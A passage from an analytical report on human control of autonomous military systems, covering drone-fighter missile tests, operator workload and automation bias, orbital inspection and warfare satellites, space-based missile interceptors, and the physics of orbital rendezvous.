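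| November 2026 | YFQ-42A | Digital | Not stated for this shot; the programme's rule requires a human decision |

Anduril has described its own shot in the most detail. In *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, Trevithick (2026) quotes Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, as saying that the company's Lattice software "ingested a target track", an operator told the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired "as instructed". The operator's approval therefore covered a single target.

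Shushnar also claims less than New Atlas, which reported that the software searched for the target and locked on. "Ingested" suggests that the aircraft received the track from elsewhere, which would make sense for a target that existed only as data. The test shows that a person's order can reach a missile, which is necessary for human control. But the operator had no real doubt about what the target was, so the test does not show whether they would have caught a wrong identification.

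The YFQ-42A fired its missile at the China Lake range in California, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026). The company focuses on the advantages of the internal weapons bay and does not mention who authorised the launch. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that earlier flights with inert missiles checked whether the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. A person presumably commanded the November shot too, but this is an inference from the programme's rule.

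The Turkish claim is the most ambitious and the hardest to interpret. Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) announced that the Kizilelma had become the first unmanned fighter to destroy a jet-powered target with a beyond-visual-range missile. Baykar and European Security & Defence (2025) date the test to 29 November, while TWZ gives 28 November. Footage from the target drone, which shows the missile hitting it almost head-on, is good evidence for the hit.

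There is much less evidence about who did what beforehand. According to Turkish Minute (2025), Baykar said that the aircraft used the missile "independently" against a target outside the operator's line of sight. The mention of an operator suggests that a person was still involved, though the phrase could be read either way. Five crewed F-16s also took part, and TWZ notes that they or people on the ground could have supplied the target's position or even controlled the Kizilelma. Baykar says that a radar of the type the Kizilelma carries marked the target, but even a fully independent radar lock would not show who gave permission to fire.

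The Australian shot followed in December. Trevithick reports that an MQ-28 hit an Australian-made Phoenix target drone with an AIM-120. Like the Turkish test, it used a real missile against a real object, so it tested parts of the engagement that the American shots did not. But everyone involved in both tests knew the target was a drone, which again removed the hardest part of the operator's job.

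### How many aircraft one person can supervise

An operator who has 50 seconds to consider one shot may have several aircraft asking for attention. Researchers who study human control of robots estimate the limit with a quantity called fan-out, the number of machines one person can manage:

aircraft per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an aircraft can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to attend to it. If each aircraft has a neglect time of 90 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, the operator can attend to three others while the first works alone, for a total of four (90/30 + 1).

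This formula assumes that the operator turns to each aircraft the moment it needs help. In practice, an aircraft may have to wait while the operator finishes something else and then remembers what that aircraft was doing. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, and her colleagues added these waiting times to the formula. With 20 seconds of waiting, each interaction effectively takes 50 seconds, and the result falls to 90/50 + 1 = 2.8, so one operator can supervise at most two aircraft.

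The formula is for an operator whose only job is supervision, but a fighter pilot also has to fly. If flying takes half of the pilot's attention, the original limit of four falls to two, and the limit with waiting falls to 1.4.

Proposals have ranged from three CCAs per crewed fighter to eight, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). By the same formula, with 30-second interactions and no waiting, each aircraft would have to operate alone for 60 seconds in a group of three or 210 seconds in a group of eight to meet the Air Force's hopes. Better mission autonomy can achieve this on a quiet patrol. During a fight, however, every new target may require a human decision, so neglect time shortens as the pilot gets busier.

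Averages also don't account for requests that arrive together. Suppose four CCAs find targets at the same moment, each with the 50-second window from the earlier example. A pilot who needs 30 seconds per decision can finish only one in time. The other three aircraft miss their planned launch point if they need approval, but fire without a completed review if the pilot only has a veto. Replacing approval with a veto therefore solves the workload problem largely by letting some shots go unchecked.

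In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on military training and simulation that operators already face "a massive cognitive load" and that connecting more sensors and aircraft risked "drowning people in the data", according to Trevithick. More data can lengthen each interaction. If each took 45 seconds instead of the original 30, the limit of four would fall to three even without any waiting.

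Cropsey gave no measurements, and the formula's inputs here are invented, so neither establishes the real limit for a CCA. Measuring it would require flights in which one pilot supervises several aircraft while flying a demanding mission.

### When people trust the machine too much

Even an operator with enough time may approve a bad recommendation because it came from a computer. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can also lead people to miss a problem because the computer gave no warning.

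The best-known military examples come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working, the Patriot's classification criteria were too broad, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what seemed to be an incoming missile.

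On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), someone ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched. The crew that shot down the Tornado had approved a mistaken recommendation, whereas whoever gave this order did not realize that it was the last decision before launch.

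In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army trained its operators to trust the software. Automation bias therefore only partly explains the Tornado's loss, and it would be unfair to blame only the Patriot crew's gullibility, since they had little time and few other sources of information. A more sceptical crew might have held fire, but only by overruling its equipment and its training while apparently under attack.

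An experiment can separate trust from some of these other causes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice. The researchers told them it came from either a human or an AI system, and varied how competent they said the adviser was. Participants could then change their answers, which let the researchers measure when people replaced their own judgment with the adviser's.

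People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference.

This suggests that a brief introduction to CCA software could make pilots too trusting. That conclusion is tentative, though, because the experiment compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not test a training course. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey. They had no professional training in the task and were not under fire. Pilots might be better at spotting errors, or they might rely more on the computer when short of time.

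### Is approval at speed still control?

Critics of military AI argue that human approval can become nominal, meaning that a person still presses the button but hardly affects the result. This could happen in the CCA example, because the pilot cannot inspect raw radar data in 50 seconds and has to rely on a symbol that the software has already labelled hostile. If the label is wrong, the pilot may have no way to tell. Refusing is also risky, because a real enemy could fire first, and it will seem less reasonable after the software has been right many times. Pressure to approve quickly could also contribute to escalation between states.

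People can also make wrong decisions without any machine. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that an enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos uses the story to argue for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions, since ground combat requires judgments about intent and context that he thinks AI cannot make. But the story also shows the weakness of human approval as a safeguard, because human judgment and several sources all supported the same conclusion. He thinks AI that combined the sensor data might have helped by flagging contradictions. Approval is most useful when the person can see something that conflicts with the recommendation,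 so hiding disagreements between sensors would make it less useful.

Armed forces can partly measure whether operators' approval is nominal. In an exercise, testers could mix false targets with real ones and count how often operators approve each kind. Approval would provide very little protection if operators approved 99 per cent of real targets and 95 per cent of false ones, but a lot if they approved only 20 per cent of the false ones. The test would need realistic time pressure and several aircraft, since operators may do well with one request and badly with four.

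#### Better interfaces

Cropsey wants to simplify the pilot's decisions. He compared a good interface to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but responds to a touch. If the pilot's choice is not "largely intuitive" in combat, he said, the Air Force probably hasn't finished its work.

A simpler display could shorten each interaction and leave more time for the decision. But a phone is easy to use because it hides its inner workings, and a pilot sometimes needs to know what the system is doing. If the radar suggests a fighter but the infrared sensor suggests something larger, a single red symbol is quick to read but dangerously incomplete. A better display would show the disagreement without the hundreds of measurements behind it. Cropsey also wants faster decisions, though he warned against speed for its own sake. Those goals can conflict if the easiest way to save time is to remove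 information that would make the operator hesitate.

The Air Force could also give the decision to someone who isn't flying a fighter, such as an operator in a portable command post. Five suppliers tested such posts in Ohio in August 2026, according to Air Force Materiel Command.

#### Narrower tasks

The need for difficult judgments also depends on the task. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less clutter than in a city. He says the sky is predictable enough that telling objects apart is "straightforward".

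This concession matters for combat aircraft, but he overstates it. Both of the Patriot's victims were in the sky, and the system still classified them as missiles. A fight may also take place near airliners, and an enemy can create clutter with jamming and decoys. A task is safer when few harmless objects could fit the description of a target. Permission to intercept missiles heading directly for the aircraft is narrower than permission to attack hostile fighters, and permission that lasts ten minutes in empty airspace is safer than permission that lasts all day near an airport. In the earlier example, reducing the number of neutral aircraft from 200 to ten cut the risk of a mistake from 18 per cent to 1 per cent without any improvement in the software.

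#### The human as a handler

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Wood (2026) proposes thinking of people who work with opaque autonomous systems as "handlers", like dog handlers. A handler cannot control a dog's every movement or fully explain its choices, but can learn what it does well, decide where to use it and remain responsible for the result. Wood recognises that machines differ from animals in many ways and offers the comparison as a starting point.

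He also follows the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in separating performance trust, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system could hit enemy vehicles reliably without accounting for nearby civilians. Another might strike less often because its designers built in more restraint. Neither a single trust score nor a record of successful missile shots would show this difference.

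Under this approach, the handler of a combat aircraft would exercise much of the human control before the engagement. The handler would choose the area, the time, the permitted targets and the number of missiles, having practised enough with the aircraft to know when it makes mistakes. These limits would still apply if jamming cut the link, and they would not require a new decision every 50 seconds. They would also make it easier to identify who is responsible for sending the aircraft.

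But someone can be responsible for a mistake without having been able to prevent it. US policy classifies an aircraft that chooses targets within a handler's limits as an autonomous weapon system. This reply is therefore an argument that a different kind of control could be good enough, not a defense of the human release decision that the Air Force promises.

The comparison with dogs also has a practical problem, because a dog's behavior changes little from day to day, while a CCA could behave differently after each change of mission software. A handler can spend months learning how one dog behaves, but a CCA's handler would need new training after each change before setting the aircraft's limits again.

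## What military space vehicles are built to do

Spacecraft operators usually have much longer to decide than a CCA pilot with 50 seconds to approve a shot. One satellite often needs hours or days to reach another, so controllers can check each manoeuvre before they order the next. Staying in contact is harder, because a satellite in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, is within range of any one ground station for only about ten minutes at a time. The autonomy that governments and companies describe in public is therefore mostly for flying, inspecting and docking. Space-based missile interceptors would leave operators much less time, because they would have to hit a missile within minutes of its launch.

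### Spaceplanes

The X-37B, built by Boeing, is a little under nine metres long and carries experiments into orbit. Boeing's *X-37B keeps pushing the edge of on-orbit testing* (2026) stresses that engineers can inspect the equipment after the flight. With most satellites, they have only the transmitted data.

A Space Force unit, the 5th Space Operations Squadron, runs the X-37B spaceplane from day to day, according to *X-37B Program Selected for Aviation Week Laureates Award in Space Category* (Ayre, 2026). It is not publicly known how much of the planning the squadron leaves to software. *Po 908 dnech ve vesmíru přistál sám*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, calls the vehicle fully autonomous, which is misleading for its months in orbit. The claim is best supported for the landing, because the X-37B glides in and cannot go around for a second attempt, and it had completed seven missions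 by March 2025.

On its seventh mission, the X-37B changed its orbit by aerobraking, which uses air resistance instead of an engine. The spaceplane dips into the upper atmosphere at the lowest point of a long, oval orbit. The drag slows it down, so it doesn't climb as high on the other side of the Earth. If the orbit ran between about 120 and 38,600 kilometres up, slowing from 10,350 to 10,340 metres per second at the lowest point would lower the highest point by nearly 700 kilometres.

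Boeing emphasises that aerobraking saves propellant, while the U.S. Space Force's *X-37B begins novel space maneuver* also lists the safe disposal of the vehicle's service module as a purpose. The depth of each pass has to be chosen carefully, because the density of the upper atmosphere varies and a pass that is too deep causes much more drag and heat. Public accounts do not make clear whether the squadron or the onboard software chose the depth.

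The X-37B's eighth mission began on 21 August 2025. Its disclosed experiments include laser communications and a quantum inertial sensor, which measures the vehicle's motion and could help it navigate when GPS is jammed. Boeing reported in April 2026 that the vehicle was still in orbit, and HuffPost Greece's *X-37B* mentioned no landing when it described the mission that autumn. A flight of more than a year would be normal, since the longest so far lasted 908 days. The Space Force does not publish a full list of what the vehicle carries, which has encouraged speculation about weapons. HuffPost Greece points out there is no public evidence of weapons tests on the fifth mission, the one it examines most closely.

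China says even less about its own spaceplane. Free Malaysia Today's *China launches reusable spacecraft for fourth time since 2020* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua as saying that the latest flight, launched in February 2026, would test reusable technology for the peaceful use of space. The first flight lasted two days, and the next two lasted 276 and 268 days. Xinhua reported that the third flight ended at the planned landing site, which suggests accurate guidance but does not show whether people on the ground helped.

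Most other information comes from outside tracking. *China's space plane appears to have released a mystery object in orbit* reports that a radar in New Zealand belonging to LeoLabs, a private tracking company, detected an unknown object near the spaceplane on 22 June 2026. According to Baker (2026), in *China's top-secret 'dragon' space plane just released another unidentified object over Earth*, the spaceplane has released at least nine objects over its flights, and nobody has properly photographed the spaceplane itself. Such an object could be a small inspection satellite, a practice target or a discarded cover. Further tracking can narrow this down. For example, an object that climbs to a higher orbit probably has an engine.

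### Inspecting another satellite

In June 2026 the US Space Force tested how quickly companies could send a spacecraft to inspect an unfamiliar satellite. The exercise, Victus Haze, involved True Anomaly's Jackal and Rocket Lab's Puma. *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission* (Dinner, 2026) describes it as the service's first tactical intercept of an orbital target. Here, "intercept" means approaching and photographing the target without hitting it.

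Jackal was already in orbit when Rocket Lab launched Puma from New Zealand on 19 June. Puma's orbit was undisclosed beforehand, but Jackal's sensors found the satellite within hours, according to OKDIARIO's *A private spacecraft chased down another satellite in orbit* (2026). Jackal then circled Puma and photographed it from several angles. It completed the task in 61 hours, 11 hours before the deadline.

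Rocket Lab had a separate task. ExecutiveBiz's *Rocket Lab Completes USSF Victus Haze TacRS Mission* (2026) gives its results against the Space Force's time limits:

| Step | Limit | Rocket Lab's time |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after receiving the order | 24 hours | 16 hours 42 minutes |
| Prepare the spacecraft for work in orbit | 72 hours | 38 hours |
| Approach and photograph another spacecraft | 84 hours | Under 59 hours |

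True Anomaly describes its method as "human command, machine control". Operators set the objective, and the company's Mosaic software planned Jackal's approach, commanded the manoeuvres and ran the imaging passes. Jackal may not have made all these decisions on board. True Anomaly reported about 2,000 contacts with the spacecraft through Mosaic during earlier trials, so at least part of the software probably runs on the ground.

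Both companies publicised their times, but neither has given a clear public figure for how close the spacecraft came to each other. The evidence comes largely from the companies. Aviation Week's *True Anomaly Eyes Next Trials After Jackal's Victus Haze Outing* (2026) attributes the claim that Jackal succeeded to True Anomaly, and Rocket Lab declared its own mission a success. The photographs are good evidence that the spacecraft reached their targets, but they provide little evidence of how Mosaic would handle a target trying to get away.

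### Preparing for orbital warfare

The Space Force also has a satellite for practising attack and defence. It launched on 12 February 2026 with two GSSAP inspection satellites. Space Delta 9, the service's orbital warfare unit, operates both this satellite and the X-37B. Aviation Week's *USSF Orbital Warfare Delta Testing Maneuverable Satellite* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon compared flying existing satellites to flying a Boeing 737, and this one to a military aircraft. He withheld its name and manufacturer.

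Gagnon claimed that the spacecraft would manoeuvre better, but not that it would be more autonomous. *Space Force to refine ‘orbital warfare’ maneuvers with new prototype* (Slayton, 2026) quotes him as saying that operators would work on "driving" the spacecraft in new ways. That suggests people will be closely involved, although they might choose a manoeuvre and leave the individual engine burns to software.

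Two companies announced similar projects in April 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Shifting gears*, Lockheed Martin plans experiments in geosynchronous orbit in 2028 and 2029 to test close approaches and the systems for commanding them. BAE Systems plans to deliver its first Ascent spacecraft in 2027. BAE says Ascent can manoeuvre, refuel, "defend and engage", but "engage" could cover anything from jamming to a physical attack. Neither company told Breaking Defense how autonomous its spacecraft would be.

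US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced on 14 September 2026 that the United States has weapons in orbit, but he would not say what type they were or whether they had been tested (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*). He also declined to say whether they physically strike a target or disrupt it in some other way, according to Western Standard's *US confirms it has weapons in space*.

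The only public detail about human control comes from a Space Force representative, who told ABC News that the weapons could be used for attack or defence "at the direction of combatant commands", the US military's joint headquarters, according to The Western Journal's *Air Force Secretary Confirms U.S. Now Has Weapons Deployed in Space*. So commanders decide when to use the weapons, but it is not publicly known whether software selects a target after they give the order.

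### Fuel for repeated manoeuvres

Manoeuvring is expensive because most satellites cannot refuel. The share of its mass that a satellite must burn as propellant is

1 − *e* to the power (−Δ*v*/*c*)

where Δ*v* is the total change in speed and *c* is the speed of the exhaust. A geosynchronous satellite typically needs about 50 metres per second of Δ*v* a year to hold its position. With an exhaust speed of 2,200 metres per second, a single manoeuvre of 300 metres per second would burn about 13 per cent of the satellite's mass and use up six years' worth of station-keeping.

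China seems to have tested a solution in 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Bets on On-Orbit Satellite Servicing with 4 Missions in 2026* reports that two Chinese satellites docked in June and carried out the first refuelling in geosynchronous orbit. Secure World Foundation, a research group that follows space security, calls the refuelling "likely" in its *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*. The more cautious wording is better because China did not explain what the satellites were doing.

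The United States refuelled a satellite in low orbit in 2007 and now plans a test in geosynchronous orbit. A tanker called Provisioner will refuel a military satellite, Tetra-5, then fill up at a depot and return to refuel it again. In a separate test, a tug called Otter will move a dead satellite. *Space Force Accelerates On-Orbit Refueling* (Albon, 2026) reports that both tests should launch in early 2027. The Tetra-5 project also aims to show autonomous approach and docking. Controllers can stay in continuous contact with a geosynchronous satellite, but docking requires many small corrections, which software can make faster than they can.

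The Space Force wants routine satellite refuelling between 2030 and 2035, according to Breaking Defense. Its chief, General Chance Saltzman, said in April that the 2027 budget was funding demonstrations. In June, however, Albon reported that the service had requested no 2027 money for the office running the demonstrations, and that the office was relying on earlier funds. Saltzman wants to know whether he could buy fewer satellites if they could move freely. Some of the savings could then pay for the tankers.

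### Russian and Chinese close approaches

Most public knowledge of other countries' manoeuvres comes from radars and telescopes, which measure where an object is and how its orbit changes. In May 2026, CSIS discussed recent cases with the Secure World Foundation. CSIS had not yet published its 2026 assessment, but Clayton Swope, who worked on it, said it would describe gradual development rather than sudden change. The table combines cases from CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) and the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*.

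| Spacecraft | What tracking shows | What people infer |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's Cosmos 2581, 2582 and 2583, launched in February 2025 | They approached one another repeatedly, as did an object released later | Growing skill in close manoeuvres |
| Five Chinese satellites in low orbit | They flew within about a kilometre of one another, and two perhaps within metres | A US general calls it practice for "dogfighting" |
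| China's SJ-21 and SJ-25, in 2025 | Repeated close approaches in geosynchronous orbit and one very large burn | Probably refuelling |
| A Russian satellite launched in June 2025 | It passed near many US and allied satellites and released an object | The Space Force calls its orbit "peculiar" |
| Russia's Cosmos 2610 to 2613, in May 2026 | They used a lot of fuel to match the orbital plane of a commercial satellite | Swope considers it threatening |

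The commercial satellite in the last row belongs to ICEYE, a company that supplies radar images to Ukraine. Swope finds the matching orbital plane more worrying than a brief close pass. Two satellites in different orbital planes can pass near each other at very high relative speeds, but a satellite in the same plane can approach slowly and stay nearby using little fuel.

Moving a satellite into that plane takes a lot of fuel. Turning an orbit by an angle *θ* at speed *v* requires a change in velocity of 2*v* sin(*θ*/2). At 7,600 metres per second, a turn of one degree takes about 133 metres per second, which would burn about 6 per cent of the satellite's mass at the exhaust speed used earlier. A government is unlikely to use this much fuel by accident, so the fuel requirement is good evidence that Russia chose the orbit deliberately, but much weaker evidence of what it plans to do there.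 The satellites could photograph the ICEYE satellite, interfere with its radar or serve as a warning.

The Space Force says Russia launched "probable" orbital anti-satellite prototypes in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025. The latest four entered orbits matching those of US national security satellites, and one prototype ejected an object near a Russian satellite during what the Space Force describes as a weapon test. The ejected object is better evidence of a weapon than the matching orbits, because an inspection satellite might also match its target's orbit. The Secure World Foundation found that countries were using only non-destructive counterspace methods, such as jamming, in actual wars.

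DefenseScoop identifies the general who spoke of dogfighting as Michael Guetlein. Victoria Samson, who co-edited the Secure World Foundation's report, objects to the term "dogfighting". She says that satellites follow orbits and do not chase one another like fighters, and that the term implies a wartime purpose that tracking hasn't established. She adds that much of the public data comes from American companies, which readily discuss Russian and Chinese satellites but not American ones. The public record may therefore make Russian and Chinese behaviour look more unusual than it is.

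Friendly satellites also make close approaches, and Britain and France have each done so in cooperation with the United States. Japan, France, India and Germany are planning or building "bodyguard" satellites to protect other satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites*. A bodyguard flying beside its own country's satellite could look, from the ground, much like an attacker practising an approach.

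#### Who chose the manoeuvre?

Tracking reveals even less about autonomy. Radar can show that a satellite's orbit changed between two measurements, and analysts can estimate the engine burn that caused the change. But the burn looks the same whether onboard software calculated it a second earlier or controllers loaded it the previous day. A satellite at level E2 on the ECSS scale, which follows a timetable, can fly the same path as one at level E4, which does its own planning.

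At the CSIS discussion, Kari Bingen, director of the CSIS Aerospace Security Project, said that the close Chinese formation was flying autonomously, and mentioned a communication delay of a couple of milliseconds. That delay is too short to matter, since human reactions take far longer. Gaps in contact are a better reason to expect some autonomy, because satellites flying metres apart may need a correction when no ground station is within range. But this is inferred from what the formation would need, and the tracking data cannot confirm it.

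The timing of a satellite's response can suggest whether ground controllers or onboard software ordered it. Suppose satellite A changes course at noon. If satellite B follows at 12:40, having passed over a ground station at 12:20, controllers could have ordered the move. If B follows at 12:01 with no station in range, onboard software becomes more likely. But controllers might have sent the order through a relay satellite or, if both satellites belong to the same country, planned both moves in advance. Timing is therefore most useful as evidence when one country's satellite responds to an unexpected move by another country's.

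Public tracking data is often too coarse for such a test. The usual format, the two-line element set, describes an orbit but does not account for later engine burns. If a satellite in low orbit speeds up by 1 metre per second, it can be about 260 kilometres from its predicted position a day later. More frequent measurements would show when it moved, but only its commands or internal records could show who or what decided to move it. A rival is unlikely to have these in a crisis, when it could matter most who or what made the decision.

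### Space-based missile interceptors

Golden Dome is a planned US missile defence system that would include interceptors in orbit. They would attack missiles in several phases of flight, including the boost phase, when the engines are still burning. A missile is easy to see then because of its hot exhaust, and it has not yet released any warheads or decoys. For an intercontinental missile, this phase lasts only about three to five minutes.

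Suppose a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds. Sensors need 60 seconds to detect the missile and establish its path, and the interceptor must hit it by 170 seconds. That leaves 110 seconds for both the decision and the interceptor's flight. At an average of 5 kilometres per second, an interceptor can reach a missile 5 × (110 − *t*) kilometres away, where *t* is the decision time in seconds.

If the decision takes longer, the interceptor must therefore be closer to the missile, and many more satellites are needed to keep one within range. Dividing the Earth's surface area by the area each interceptor can cover gives an estimate of the number needed. OKDIARIO's *The U.S. just ran the first test of its Golden Dome shield* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses costs for Congress, based an estimate on 7,800 interceptor satellites. The table shows how many missiles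 that fleet could stop if the missiles all launched from one place.

| Decision time | Reach of each interceptor | Satellites needed per missile | Missiles that 7,800 satellites could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 550 km | About 540 | 14 |
| 30 seconds | 400 km | About 1,000 | 7 |
| 60 seconds | 250 km | About 2,600 | 3 |

This very rough calculation assumes evenly spaced satellites with one interceptor each, no gaps or overlaps, and no misses, but the trade-off would remain in a more realistic model. Giving a person a minute to decide cuts the number of missiles the fleet can stop from 14 to three, which creates a strong incentive to take people out of the decision or have them make it in advance. A commander could, for example, authorise attacks on any missile launched from a certain area during the next hour. The system would then have to tell a missile from a rocket carrying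 a satellite, with almost no time for a person to catch a mistake.

Interceptors that attack an intercontinental missile after its engines stop allow more time. The missile coasts through space for roughly 20 minutes, which is enough for a person to review the tracking data, but the interceptor may then have to pick out the real warhead among decoys.

The interceptor programme is still at an early stage. The Space Force has awarded 12 companies, including True Anomaly, up to $3.2 billion in total to develop prototypes. By August 2026 all 12 had passed the first of four stages, which covered design and component tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Guetlein* (2026). Flight tests should begin in 2027, and ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* puts a final test against a missile in flight in 2029. The Space Force has promised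 an initial capability in 2028, according to *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome*. It can meet both dates only if the initial capability does not require passing the final test.

It is not publicly clear who would authorise an interceptor to attack. The Pentagon has announced one autonomous Golden Dome test, in June 2026, but it involved a laser rather than an interceptor in orbit. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said the laser system autonomously detected, targeted and defeated drones and cruise missiles. His statement does not make clear whether a person approved each shot or only switched the system on. Guetlein, who now runs Golden Dome, says that once the interceptors have passed all four stages, the production decision will depend on whether they are affordable and can be built in large numbers. None of the stages he described tests whether a person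 could approve a shot in time.

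## How a spacecraft approaches another on its own

Two satellites in low Earth orbit can each travel at 7.7 kilometres per second while the gap between them changes by a few centimetres per second. A satellite may need an hour and a half to gain 9.4 kilometres on another, a distance that two fighters closing at 500 metres per second cover in 19 seconds. People could make most of the decisions at the satellites' pace if they always knew where both satellites were and could send a command at the right moment. Often neither is possible in low orbit, so engineers design the spacecraft to make some of the decisions itself.

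A satellite 400 kilometres up circles the Earth in about 93 minutes and is in contact with a ground station for only ten minutes per pass. Because the Earth turns, many orbits miss the station entirely. More stations or relay satellites shorten the gaps in contact, though an enemy could jam either. Controllers can load a timetable of burns to cover a gap, but it depends on predicting where the satellite and its target will be.

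That prediction is often too poor for a close approach. *Design Challenges and Safety Concept for the AVANTI Experiment* (Gaias and Ardaens, 2016) describes a German plan for one satellite to approach another that sends it no data, from about 10 kilometres away to a few hundred metres. Public tracking data typically gives a satellite's position along its path only to within 1.5 kilometres, and the mission's radar could not tell the two satellites apart when they were less than 5 kilometres from each other. The approaching satellite's camera would therefore be the only useful source of information for much of the approach.

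Fuel also matters more than in air combat. A fighter pilot who overshoots can turn round and refuel after landing, but most satellites cannot refuel, so their operators want to catch an error early, while correcting it takes little fuel.

### Why thrusting forward makes a satellite fall behind

The Apollo 11 astronaut Michael Collins wrote about how strange this kind of flying is. Edlund (2021) recounts his example, in which a crew catches a target directly ahead by slowing down. This drops the spacecraft into a lower orbit, where it circles the Earth in less time. *The Delicate Dance of Orbital Rendezvous* (2019) explains that if the crew thrusts towards the target instead, the spacecraft rises to a higher orbit and falls farther behind.

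Engineers calculate this motion with the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which date from 1960. They describe how an approaching spacecraft, the chaser, moves as seen from a target in a circular orbit. Sportelli, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, use them in this form:

ẍ − 2*n*ẏ − 3*n*²*x* = *u*₁

ÿ + 2*n*ẋ = *u*₂

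z̈ + *n*²*z* = *u*₃

- *x* is the chaser's height above the target, *y* is its distance ahead along the orbit, and *z* is its distance to the side, out of the plane of the orbit. All three are zero at the target.
- One dot means a velocity and two dots mean an acceleration, so ẋ is how fast the chaser is rising and ẍ is how fast that speed is changing.
- *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the accelerations that the chaser's engine produces in the *x*, *y* and *z* directions.
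- *n* is the rate at which the target circles the Earth, in radians per second. It equals √(*μ*/*r*³), where *r* is the distance from the Earth's centre to the target and *μ* is the gravitational constant multiplied by the Earth's mass.

The terms with 2*n* cause the odd behaviour. They mean that forward motion pushes the chaser upwards, and upward motion pushes it back.

Suppose the chaser coasts in a circular orbit 1 kilometre below the target. Then *x* stays at −1, so ẋ and ẍ are zero, and *u*₁ is zero because the engine is off. The first equation becomes −2*n*ẏ + 3*n*² = 0, which gives ẏ = 1.5*n* kilometres per second. One revolution lasts 2*π*/*n* seconds, so the chaser moves ahead by 1.5*n* × 2*π*/*n* = 3*π*, or about 9.4, kilometres per revolution.

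The *n* cancels, so the answer is the same at any altitude. *Navigation Accuracy Guidelines for Orbital Formation Flying* (Carpenter and Alfriend, 2003) derives the same rule, 3*π* times the difference in height, and extends it to oval orbits.

A chaser 30 kilometres behind its target could thus catch up by dropping 1 kilometre, coasting, and climbing back. In a 400-kilometre orbit this takes between three and four revolutions, or just under six hours. The descent and the climb each need two burns of only about 0.28 metres per second.

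Thrusting straight at the target works for only a few minutes. If the chaser is 100 metres behind in the same orbit and pushes itself forward at 0.1 metres per second, it gains about 42 metres in the first 11 minutes. After 19 minutes it is 100 metres behind again, and after one revolution it is 1.7 kilometres farther behind than when it started. A direct approach is therefore practical only over short distances, and it needs frequent corrections that use fuel.

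Small errors grow in the same way. If a forward burn is wrong by 1 centimetre per second, the chaser will be about 170 metres from its predicted position one revolution later. Delays also cause large errors. A chaser 1 kilometre below its target gains 1.7 metres on it every second, so if the command to stop must wait one revolution for the next ground contact, the chaser overshoots by 9.4 kilometres.

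Better navigation reduces the risk that a spacecraft will drift out of position, but doesn't eliminate it. Carpenter and Alfriend consider a satellite that must stay 60 metres from another, give or take 20. They estimate that even with navigation accurate to 6 centimetres in position and 2 millimetres per second in velocity, the satellite has a 20 per cent chance of drifting out of that range within about five orbits.

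### From sensor to engine

An approaching spacecraft repeatedly takes measurements, estimates its position relative to the target, plans a manoeuvre, checks the plan and fires its thrusters. It changes sensors as it gets closer. ADRAS-J, a satellite built by the Japanese company Astroscale, approached a discarded rocket stage in 2024. According to Astroscale (2024), it began at several hundred kilometres by navigating using only the direction to the stage, then compared its observations with a model of the stage, and at 50 metres used lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

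Direction alone does not give the distance to a target, because a small object nearby can look like the same bright dot as a large one far away. *Towards Robust Angles-Only Relative Orbit Navigation* (Scalvini, 2025) notes that earlier work overcame this by using the chaser's approach manoeuvres. If the chaser moves 10 metres sideways, a target 1 kilometre away shifts by 0.57 degrees in the camera image, and one 2 kilometres away shifts by half as much. The chaser can calculate the distance from this shift if its own movement is known accurately.

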